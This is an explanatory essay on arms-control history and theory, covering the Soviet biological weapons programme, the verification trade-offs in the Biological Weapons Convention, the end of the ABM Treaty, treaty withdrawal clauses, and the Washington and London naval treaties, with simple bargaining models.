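In 1971 a group of senior scientists told the Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. They also wanted money for the field, in which they were competing for resources. Once the programme existed, the officers and officials who ran it had jobs and budgets to protect, and they were also the people who reported on it to the political leaders. What looks from outside like cheating by a unified state may be the work of a few institutions that its leaders can't easily control.

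Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon ended the biological programme in 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion.

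The Federation of American Scientists summarizes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that this deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. But in a 2014 statement, after interviewing former Soviet officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee papers that researchers have seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. It is safer to say that the false reports gave the programme a useful excuse than that they caused it.

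### Why a state may refuse inspections

Inspections would have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, yet states rarely agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't explain this by itself, because a state that wants others to trust it can open its territory to them. But inspectors also learn other things. A visit to a base to look for forbidden weapons may reveal how to attack the base.

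Their model has a monitoring state, A, and a state that might arm, B. A deal will deter B from cheating secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where τ is the chance that A detects a year of cheating, λ is the chance that a year's secret work succeeds, k is what it costs, and G is B's gain from success compared with the punishment it would otherwise face. S is the amount the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most that A can offer B for complying and then take away. δ is the weight they give to the next year compared with this one.

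Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed issues are worth 20 in total. In a conflict A would expect 15 and B would expect 3, so conflict would waste 2 (S). Secret weapons would raise B's expectation to 16, so G is 13. If δ is 0.95 and k is 0.2, A needs closer monitoring when the weapon is easier to build. A must be about 49% likely to catch B's work if that work has a 10% chance of success each year, and about 85% likely if the chance of success is 15%.

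Inspections also have to be safe for B. If access to B's sites improves A's prospects in a conflict, A may be tempted to use what it learns. In the example with a 10% chance of success, the deal fails if inspections raise A's expectation from 15 to more than about 15.9, because A and B could then get more in total by breaking the deal than by keeping it. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter B and low enough to be safe for B. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

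The Soviet Union refused inspections and had a weapons programme to hide. Iraq also obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. One explanation is that it feared the United States would use inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments therefore learn little from a refusal, since an innocent state may give the same reasons for refusing as a guilty one.

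### Laboratories with two uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine which weapons make this trade-off worst. Almost all military technology is dual-use, meaning it also has civilian uses, but it varies in two ways. Some weapons are easier to tell apart from civilian products, so agreements on them need less monitoring. Some technologies are more widely used in the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors might learn more that has nothing to do with the agreement. The paper compares 24 technologies and 29 attempts to control them. The table gives examples of the four combinations.

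| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian products** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections or monitoring from outside |
| **Hard to tell from civilian products** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

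Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", because states there need close inspections but find them too risky to accept. Biological weapons are close to it. The organisms are microscopic and many have peaceful uses, so weapons work is hard to distinguish from medicine. The weapons belong to small specialized military units, as nuclear weapons do, but biotechnology is spread throughout the civilian economy. Inspections might therefore expose many commercial secrets but few military ones.

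Biopreparat blurred this division between military and civilian work. To be sure about the Soviet Union, inspectors would have had to look inside pharmaceutical plants and agricultural institutes as well as army laboratories. When a country spreads a secret programme across more legitimate sites, everyone else has to open more legitimate sites to inspection.

Dual use does not rule out inspections, though. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows routine inspections of chemical plants. Governments accepted this even though the chemical industry is also large and full of trade secrets.

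### The protocol of 2001

The convention's parties tried to add a system of checks. Experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994, and negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft, which would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and accept occasional visits. A party could also have asked for an investigation of a suspected breach, and a new organization would have run the system.

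In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its delegate said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks did not resume.

Coe and Vaynman's model fits these objections closely. The draft gave host governments control over much of what visitors could see, partly to protect drug companies, but this also made violations easier to hide. Stricter visits would have answered the complaint about cheating but strengthened the one about secrets. The American government also had military secrets in this field. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the government had been running secret biological defence projects, some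 of which officials had debated because they came close to what the convention forbids.

But the model alone doesn't explain the politics. Britain and other European countries also had large drug industries, yet they wanted to keep working on the text. In the same year, the Bush administration rejected the Kyoto Protocol and gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, so it may have disliked this kind of agreement for broader reasons. The American objections show that the trade-off was real, but not that a government more friendly to treaties would have judged it too severe.

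It is also uncertain whether the protocol would have exposed Biopreparat. The visits to Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994 were informative even though the hosts lied, which suggests inspections can work. But the visitors knew where to look because Pasechnik had told them. Under the protocol, the Soviet government would have chosen what to declare, and it already had a civilian cover story for most of the sites.

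### Accusations and talks since 2022

The American government still doubts that Russia complies with the convention. The U.S. State Department's annual report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (April 2025), warned that Russian research raised concerns about its compliance, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper's summary is milder than the department's reports of 2021 to 2024, which assessed that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating the convention. The public versions of those reports give little evidence, so outsiders can't check the claim.

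Russia's official position is that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme. This contradicts both Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement that Russia signed in 1992.

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity in Ukraine. UN officials said they were not aware of any such programme. After a consultative meeting in Geneva failed to reach agreement, Russia complained to the Security Council. In November only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, and any of the three opponents could have vetoed it if it had received them. *Arms Control Today*, in a feature copied on Longterm Wiki, counts the Russian charges among the events that brought the parties back to discussing verification.

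The parties set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the convention. It decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. A session in December 2025 ended without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025), and the group had to schedule more meetings for 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly supported the draft report by August 2026, but Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Russia wanted the text to leave room for proposals such as its own on declaring overseas military laboratories, a subject it had also raised in the failed trilateral talks. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

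When the session closed on 21 August, delegates had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were, because the remaining text covered some of the most disputed issues and governments could withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole report failed. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

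The group has five working days left to finish its report, at a tenth session that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. The report is due to go to a conference of all the parties in 2027. The draft's only step on verification would be to have that conference set up another working group. In February the United States proposed that the new group consider checks only on the convention's ban on acquiring biological weapons and its requirement to destroy existing ones. Many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and the February session left the question open.

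## Why did the ABM Treaty end, and what followed?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles, ended on 13 June 2002, six months after the United States gave notice that it was leaving. The treaty had survived a Soviet breach in the 1980s but ended through a withdrawal that followed its rules.

### How a defence can drive an arms race

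The treaty assumed that a defence on one side would push the other side to build more missiles. Each country relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country thinks 200 of its warheads must reach the enemy to deter an attack, and that only 30% would survive an enemy first strike. It needs about 667 warheads. If the enemy then builds a defence that can stop 200, the country needs 400 survivors and therefore about 1,333 warheads. In general it needs

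N = (D + I) / s

where D is the number that must arrive, I the number the defence can stop, and s the share that survives a first strike. In this example, every warhead the defence can stop calls for more than three new ones.

Missile defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after a first strike. The Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense*, a 2002 report for the US Congress, explains that the defended country might therefore think it could safely strike first, and that its rival, expecting this, might fire before it lost its missiles. With defences limited, both sides could accept limits on offensive missiles, which is why Russian officials called the treaty the "cornerstone of strategic stability".

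Limiting defences did not by itself stop the offensive build-up. Over the next fifteen years both countries added thousands of warheads, largely by putting several on each missile. But they also agreed to their first limits on offensive missiles the day they signed the ABM Treaty, and from the late 1980s they negotiated deep cuts while the ban on nationwide defences was in force.

### What the 1972 treaty allowed

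The 1972 treaty banned missile defence of a country's whole territory. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where its system ran only briefly before going inactive in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1996). Neither side therefore had to plan for more than 100 interceptors on the other side.

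The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying interceptors and radars based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It did not restrict research, because neither side could monitor the other's laboratories, and it allowed defences against shorter-range missiles.

Under the treaty, each side could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards. A large radar deep inside a country could guide interceptors as well as give warning, and it took years to build. The rule therefore lengthened the breakout time, the time a state needs, once it starts breaking the rules, to gain an advantage that the others cannot undo. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other instruments, and both promised not to obstruct this monitoring. A joint commission handled questions about compliance.

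### Two disputes in the 1980s

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the ABM Treaty because it faced the wrong way, but the government continued its denials in public. At a treaty review in August 1988, the United States called the radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty, according to a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988).

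In October 1989, Foreign Minister Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the station's purpose. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle it.

The United States never used the breach to end the treaty. The radar station was unfinished, so the Soviet Union had gained nothing from it. Moscow also wanted a new agreement on offensive missiles, which Washington was reluctant to sign while the radar stood. This gave the United States leverage that it had lacked over Soviet biological weapons. It also helped that the station was too large to hide from satellites.

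The United States started the second dispute. In 1983 President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that included lasers in space. In October 1985 his administration announced a "broad" reading of the treaty, which allowed the United States to test such weapons but not deploy them. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, and in a separate agreed statement the parties said they would discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles". On the broad reading, the ban on testing in space covered only the kinds of technology known in 1972. Defenders of the "narrow" reading replied that the word "currently" showed the definition also covered later inventions.

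Moscow, several NATO allies and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, objected. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States considered the broad reading justified but would keep to the narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, kept defending the broad reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* noted that both countries had followed the narrow one for fifteen years. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, concluded from the ratification record that senators had understood they were approving a ban on developing such weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

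The broad reading could have greatly weakened the treaty without anyone leaving it. Allies and senators could resist that reading by arguing about what the text meant, but they had much less basis for opposing a later president's use of the withdrawal clause.

### Who decides what is a supreme interest?

Article XV of the treaty made it "of unlimited duration" but let either party leave if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing party had to give six months' notice and describe those events.

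The words "if it decides" make the conditions less strict than they sound. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who observed that the clause lets the withdrawing party alone judge whether the conditions are met. The other party could not appeal to a court, and its consent was unnecessary. In practice, the clause required only a delay and an explanation.

The United States gave several reasons for withdrawing in its notice of 13 December 2001. It said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It also said that various states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had shown they were willing to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The full text is in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM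 Treaty*.

An outside judge might have doubted that the withdrawal met the treaty's standard. The end of the Soviet Union was extraordinary, but it had made the United States safer. The notice alluded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the attackers used hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped. No hostile smaller state had yet tested a missile that could reach American territory. Joe Biden, then a senator, said the threats did not meet the treaty's standard, but he doubted that this "nice legal argument" could stop the president.

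### From collapse of the Soviet Union to withdrawal

The Soviet collapse removed much of the American reason for wanting the treaty. Russia was poorer and its nuclear forces were shrinking, so Washington had less to fear from a Russian build-up in response to American defences. American officials also grew more worried about North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which they thought the threat of retaliation might not deter. Interceptor technology had improved enough to make a limited defence look possible, although two of the first three intercept tests of the planned system failed.

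These developments did not make withdrawal inevitable, since the Clinton administration faced all of them and tried to amend the treaty instead. In 1999 it planned to put 100 interceptors in Alaska, designed to stop perhaps 20 missiles, and it offered to keep many of the treaty's other limits. Russia refused because it doubted that the smaller states could soon threaten the United States and feared that the Americans could easily expand the system later. In September 2000 President Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor, saying he lacked confidence in the technology.

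President Bush wanted a much wider range of defences, based on land, at sea and perhaps in space. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that President Putin said Russia had been ready to modify the treaty in 2001, but the Americans would discuss only how to leave it together. Defense Secretary Rumsfeld admitted that "the better part of the year" had gone into looking for a way to do so. This suggests that the new administration's dislike of the treaty contributed to its end, along with the strategic changes.

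Washington had also considered other ways around the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements* argued that the treaty had expired with the Soviet Union in 1991. In 1997 the Clinton administration signed a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as Soviet successors, but never sent it to the Senate, partly because it feared senators would reject it to kill the treaty. The Bush administration did not openly adopt the expiry argument. Its deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said the United States would withdraw before it violated the treaty.

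Two days before the withdrawal took effect, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued to stop it. They argued that a president needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses to end a treaty. A federal judge dismissed the case that December without deciding the question.

### The first year proved both sides wrong

Critics of the withdrawal had predicted an arms race in which Russia would keep or enlarge its nuclear forces and China would build more missiles, leading India and then Pakistan to do the same. Russian officials had warned that more than 30 other agreements could collapse. Supporters had predicted that effective defences would follow quickly once the treaty ended.

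Russia's immediate response was mild. Putin called the withdrawal "mistaken" but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long had the means to overcome missile defences. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. This was largely symbolic because START II had never entered into force, as Boese (2002) pointed out in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*. Putin and Bush had signed a new treaty on reducing warheads three weeks earlier. Moscow had once said that it would leave the original START treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, but it stayed in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*.

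Joseph Cirincione, a critic who had expected an international backlash, admitted in the Carnegie Endowment's *No ABM Treaty, No Missile Defense* (2002) that the world had gone on "without a hiccup". He attributed this to American power, sympathy after September 11, Putin's decision to align Russia with the West, and the fact that there was still no missile defence to respond to.

The last reason is probably the strongest. Boese's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* reviewed the results a year after the treaty ended and found little progress. The administration planned to deploy ten ground-based interceptors in 2004 and ten more in 2005. Most of this plan might have been legal under the treaty, since the first six interceptors in Alaska had begun as part of a test site. The system had hit its target in five of eight tests, but the tests were highly scripted. A transponder on the target helped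 guide the interceptor, and the decoys did not resemble warheads. Britain had agreed to let the United States upgrade a radar in Yorkshire, but the Pentagon could name no other new cooperation with an ally.

Boese found no country known to have started or expanded a build-up in response. He also warned that a year was too short to judge either forecast, since weapons programmes take much longer to show results.

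### Weapons that came later

In March 2018 Putin presented new strategic weapons, including a hypersonic glider that can manoeuvre on its way to a target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He said Russia had built them because the United States left the ABM Treaty. The designs partly support this claim, since a torpedo that crosses an ocean or a missile that can approach from any direction makes most sense as a way around missile defences.

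But Soviet engineers were already working on gliders in the 1980s, when the treaty was in force and Moscow was worried about Reagan's missile defence programme. Russia also had to replace ageing missiles, and its leaders wanted weapons that displayed the country's status. Putin had reason to reassure Russians in 2001, when he said that Russia could already defeat any defence, and to blame Washington in 2018.

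The American system that Russia faced was small. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed, although the treaty would not have let it put them in Alaska and California to defend the whole country. Under the formula above, with 30% surviving, Russia would need about 147 more warheads to offset 44 perfect interceptors. The real effect was smaller because the United States would fire several interceptors at each warhead. Russia did not need exotic weapons to get past this system, but it worried about what the United States might build later, and the treaty had been the only legal limit on that.

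Both sides deployed fewer strategic warheads after 2002, and Russia signed New START in 2010 despite its complaints about American missile defences. The American withdrawal probably influenced the kind of weapons Russia built more than the number it deployed. Multiple warheads on land-based missiles are a partial exception, because Russia kept them after START II failed. But START II was already in trouble, because the Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on American ratification of the 1997 ABM agreements, which the Senate never considered.

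China had more reason to worry about a limited defence. Around 2001 it had roughly 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, about the number that Clinton's system was meant to stop. China was never a party to the ABM Treaty, but the treaty protected its small arsenal without placing any obligations on it. Still, the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. The stockpile then grew quickly, passing 600 by 2024. The delay of nearly twenty years after the treaty ended suggests other causes as well, including China's greater wealth, its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan and its fear of accurate conventional weapons. American defences may have contributed, but there is no good way to measure how much.

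The treaty's end is most clearly linked to later American programmes. In 2020 a ship-launched interceptor destroyed a target representing a long-range missile, a test that the treaty would have banned. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national defence, later called Golden Dome, which would use interceptors in space against missiles from Russia, China and smaller states. The treaty had prohibited such a defence. Its end made Golden Dome lawful, but Trump's order came 23 years later, and the project also responds to newer Russian and Chinese weapons. If the United States does build a large defence, the early critics may prove right about the mechanism, although it will have taken decades longer than they expected.

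How much the withdrawal mattered depends on the alternative. If Russia had accepted Clinton's amendments, the United States could have deployed the same interceptors in Alaska, and Moscow and Beijing might have reacted similarly. The main difference would have been that the amended treaty still limited more ambitious defences.

### Why treaties include a way out

Helfer treats a withdrawal clause as a kind of insurance. Governments cannot foresee how a treaty will work out, so more of them will join, and make deeper commitments, if they can leave a treaty that turns out badly for them.

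A hypothetical example shows how the right to withdraw can make a state willing to join a treaty. Suppose state A considers a ten-year treaty. There is a 70% chance that conditions stay as expected and A gains 2 units a year, and a 30% chance that conditions change immediately and A loses 6 units a year. If A cannot leave, its expected result is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4, so it refuses to join. If A can leave on a year's notice, it loses 6 units only once in the bad case. Its expected result is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 6 = 12.2, so it joins.

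But B needs some confidence that A will stay. Suppose B must spend 8 at the start, perhaps to scrap factories, and then gains 2 for each year that A remains. B gains 12 overall if A stays for ten years and loses 6 if A leaves after one. If q is the chance that A leaves after one year rather than ten, B's expected gain is 12 − 18q. With q at 30%, B expects to gain 6.6, and the clause has made both states better off. If leaving is so easy that A would do it over a minor inconvenience, and q rises above two thirds, B expects a loss and either refuses to join or joins and does as little as possible.

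Helfer concludes that negotiators must make exit hard enough to deter opportunism but not so hard that states refuse to join or break the rules when compliance becomes burdensome. He doubts that anyone can set this balance precisely. Few treaties outside trade are backed by a real threat of penalties, so much depends on reputation, the loss of benefits and pressure from outside the treaty. His chapter *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites a study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 randomly chosen treaties, which found that 60% had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements had none. Treaties that members were tempted to break tended to have longer notice periods for withdrawal.

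The ABM Treaty let either side withdraw if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. In May 1972 Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet delegation that the United States might withdraw on those grounds if the two countries had not agreed on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. Being able to say this made a commitment of unlimited duration easier for Washington to accept. The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed for another 25. It then withdrew publicly and with notice, whereas the Soviet Union had built a radar that violated the treaty and lied about it. Yet the withdrawal clause also let one government end the treaty over the other's objections, for reasons no one else had the power to review.

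The treaty's six-month notice period did little to protect Russia, because it was far too short to build a counterweight. Russia did not need one, mainly because the Americans would take years to deploy anything. The threat of retaliation did little to deter withdrawal either, because Russia could not afford the nationwide defence it would then be free to build.

### Treaties with no exit clause

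Article 56 of the Vienna Convention generally bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, and a state that relies on one of the exceptions must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer describes the rule as a presumption that a state can rebut, and says scholars still disagree about what evidence is enough and which kinds of treaty qualify. Peace treaties and border treaties are the usual examples of agreements that a state should not be able to leave.

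Even a firm ban on withdrawal may not stop a determined state from leaving. Several countries that had withdrawn from the League of Nations in the 1930s escaped even its mild sanctions, which is partly why the United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia left in 1965 anyway. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency.

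All of them returned within a few years. They accepted the fiction that they had only stopped taking part for a while, and often paid some of the dues for the years they missed. Some lawyers see this as proof that leaving was illegal. Helfer thinks it may equally show that barring withdrawal is a poor way to keep states cooperating. After the departures from UNESCO, the United States successfully proposed an amendment to its constitution that gave members the right to withdraw.

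## What happens to an agreement when its members' relative power changes?

Governments negotiate an agreement based on how strong each of them is at the time, but their relative strength later changes. The United States, far stronger than its treaty partner after the Soviet collapse, chose to leave the ABM Treaty rather than amend it. Japan's departure from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s seems to be the opposite case, in which a rising state refused the old terms. The INF and New START treaties had a further difficulty because China, whose arsenal was growing fastest, belonged to neither.

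### Why states may fail to strike a new bargain

Suppose that an agreement is worth 100 a year to two states together. Without it, the stronger state would get 60 a year and the weaker 20. The agreement gives the stronger 70 and the weaker 30, so each gains 10 a year by keeping it.

Later, the weaker state grows until it could get 45 a year without a deal, while the other state could get 35. The rising state now wants to leave, because the old split gives it only 30. But the two states together would still lose 20 a year without an agreement, and both would do better under any split that gave the rising state between 45 and 65. A shift in power can therefore explain why a state wants new terms, but not why the two sides fail to agree on them.

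An agreement might allow only a few ways to divide its benefits. Suppose one state has to lead, so the only possible splits are 70 to 30 one way or the other. Neither split works, since each state would get more than 30 on its own. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that this doesn't rule out a bargain. The states could toss a coin for the larger share, and each would expect 50, which is better than having no deal. But the loser would then do better by leaving, and nobody could make it stay. The underlying problem is that neither state can bind itself to accept the result.

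Prestige can have the same effect. A government that wants to be seen as an equal may accept a 50 percent share but refuse 49 percent, and money or concessions on other subjects may not make up the difference.

The problem is harder if the stronger state sees the change coming. Suppose it could use its present advantage to secure 60 a year permanently, for instance by building a lead that its rival could never close. The rising state can't prevent this by promising it a generous share forever, because once the rising state can get 45 alone it will never settle for less, which leaves the other state at most 55. Even if the rising state handed over the entire 100 in the first year, the stronger state would do better to break the agreement now if it expected their relationship to last more than eight years after that.

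Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus, the amount the two sides save by agreeing. The example meets this condition for states that care a great deal about the future, because the rising state's prospects without a deal improve by 25 and the surplus is 20. If they had improved by only 15, to 35, the rising state could credibly have promised to leave the other state 65, and the agreement could have lasted.

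If the same shift of 25 came in five yearly steps, each step would be smaller than the surplus, so the condition would no longer guarantee a breakdown. But a patient state could still compare 60 a year now with 55 in the end. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* presents a model of this kind, in which relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war.

Powell's argument about war needs adjusting for treaties. A state that wins a war may disarm the loser, but a state that ends a treaty leaves its rival free to grow and arm. Leaving a treaty early makes sense only if a few years' head start brings a lasting advantage, which is more plausible for a fast-moving technology such as AI than it was for battleships.

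Some concessions also strengthen the other side for the next negotiation. Powell's examples are strategic territories such as the Golan Heights. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, the states never fight as long as small concessions produce small changes in power, but they fight if one concession causes a large shift. Powell calculates that if fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, war between patient states becomes certain once a concession raises the other side's chance of winning by 25 percentage points.

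Bargaining can stall even when neither side expects the other to cheat. A long future helps to enforce a deal, because cheats have more to lose, but Fearon argues that it also gives states a reason to hold out for better terms. In one of his examples, two states must choose between two deals. Each state gains 1 a year from getting its preferred deal instead of the other, and loses 5 a year while there is no deal. If both discount the future at 10% a year, they settle after a year on average in the model's slowest outcome. At 5% the average doubles to two years, because the future gains from better terms count for more relative to the losses from waiting.

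That result assumes only two possible deals. When states can offer compromises and know each other's position, most models predict that they will settle at once. Fearon found that theory gives no clear answer when each state can hide how badly it needs a deal, and long standoffs remain possible.

### The naval ratios of 1922 and 1930

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first naval treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923. The official British text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), sets separate limits on the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and other large gun-armed warships) and aircraft carriers. The five powers also agreed to scrap many existing ships and, with a few exceptions, to start no new capital ships for ten years.

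The Washington treaty let each navy have as many smaller warships as it liked, as long as each ship weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns of no more than 8 inches. The navies began competing in this category, building cruisers right up to the size limit. The treaty also counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it weighed more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to weigh less.

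The London treaty, signed on 22 April 1930, closed both gaps. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, redefines a carrier to include ships of any size and limits the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. France and Italy did not join the part with these limits.

| Type of ship | Treaty | United States (tons) | British Empire (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US |
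|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

A 60% limit was less unfair to Japan than it looks, because a fleet loses strength as it moves away from its bases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of naval strength and keeps 25 in the Atlantic, that Japan has 60, and that a fleet loses 30% of its strength crossing the Pacific. The American fleet would reach Japan with 52.5 units against Japan's 60, and the Japanese fleet would reach Hawaii with 42 against 75, so each navy would be stronger in its own waters. If Japan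 also had 100 units, it would have 100 against 52.5 near home and 70 against 75 off Hawaii, almost matching the Americans there.

The Washington treaty preserved this effect of distance by restricting bases in the Pacific. The United States promised not to add to its bases in the Philippines or Guam, Britain promised the same for Hong Kong, and Japan for islands such as Formosa (now Taiwan). The promises did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. But better ships and aircraft could reduce the effect of distance. If crossing the Pacific weakened the American fleet by only 10%, it would arrive off Japan with 67.5 units against Japan's 60, and Japan would need a limit of 67.5% of the American one to match it there. Technology could therefore make the agreed ratio unsafe for Japan even if both sides kept to the treaty.

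Governments also read the ratios as rankings. When France ratified the Washington treaty, its representative declared that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of the countries' interests at sea and could not be extended to other classes of ship.

### Japan gives notice

Before the 1930 London conference, Japan's navy insisted on 70% of American strength. The treaty allowed Japan 367,050 tons across the four classes it limited, and the United States 526,200. Japan's total was only about 1,300 tons short of 70%, less than one large destroyer. Japan got only 60% in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to delay its last three. Until the first of those was finished, which could not happen before 1936, Japan's heavy cruisers would amount to 72% of the American tonnage. The terms could be divided quite finely, and the diplomats had found a compromise.

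Japan's government ratified the London Naval Treaty of 1930 over the objections of its naval general staff. That November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who died the following year. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Mineo Ōsumi, forced out many of the officers who had supported the naval treaties.

Powell describes how such a struggle can end an agreement that benefits the country as a whole. Suppose a country has 100 to share out if it keeps a treaty and 80 if it ends it. Whichever faction governs takes 70% and the other gets 30%. The governing faction has a 50% chance of staying in power with the treaty and a 90% chance without it. It expects 50 if it keeps the treaty and 52.8 if it ends it. The other faction could make both better off by promising to share the gains, but the governing faction would have no reason to believe that its rival would keep the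 promise once in power.

At talks in London in 1934, Japan asked for the same overall naval limit as the United States and Britain, and the Americans refused. Secretary of State Cordell Hull said in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) that nations should have equal security, but that countries with different defensive needs should not all have equal armaments. Nobody offered a middle figure that both sides would accept. Japan could hardly settle for 80% of the American limit if it wanted recognition as an equal, and the Americans had reason to think that a larger Japanese fleet would make Japan's next demand harder to refuse.

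Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the Washington treaty. Ending the treaty on 31 December 1936, the earliest date allowed, required two years' notice, so Japan acted two days before the deadline. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, so Japan could not leave while the others stayed bound by it. The London treaty also expired on 31 December 1936, without any notice, except for its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which had no time limit.

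Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected Japan's notice that it would leave the naval treaty. The treaty still had two years to run, which gave the powers time to negotiate. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the next month. The United States, Britain and France then signed a replacement. The preamble in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* names neither Japan nor Italy. Fearon suggests that the fear of being left out can push a reluctant state to settle, but exclusion from an arms treaty does a state little harm, since it may build what it likes. By 1938 the three members had raised their limit on battleship size because they suspected Japan of exceeding it.

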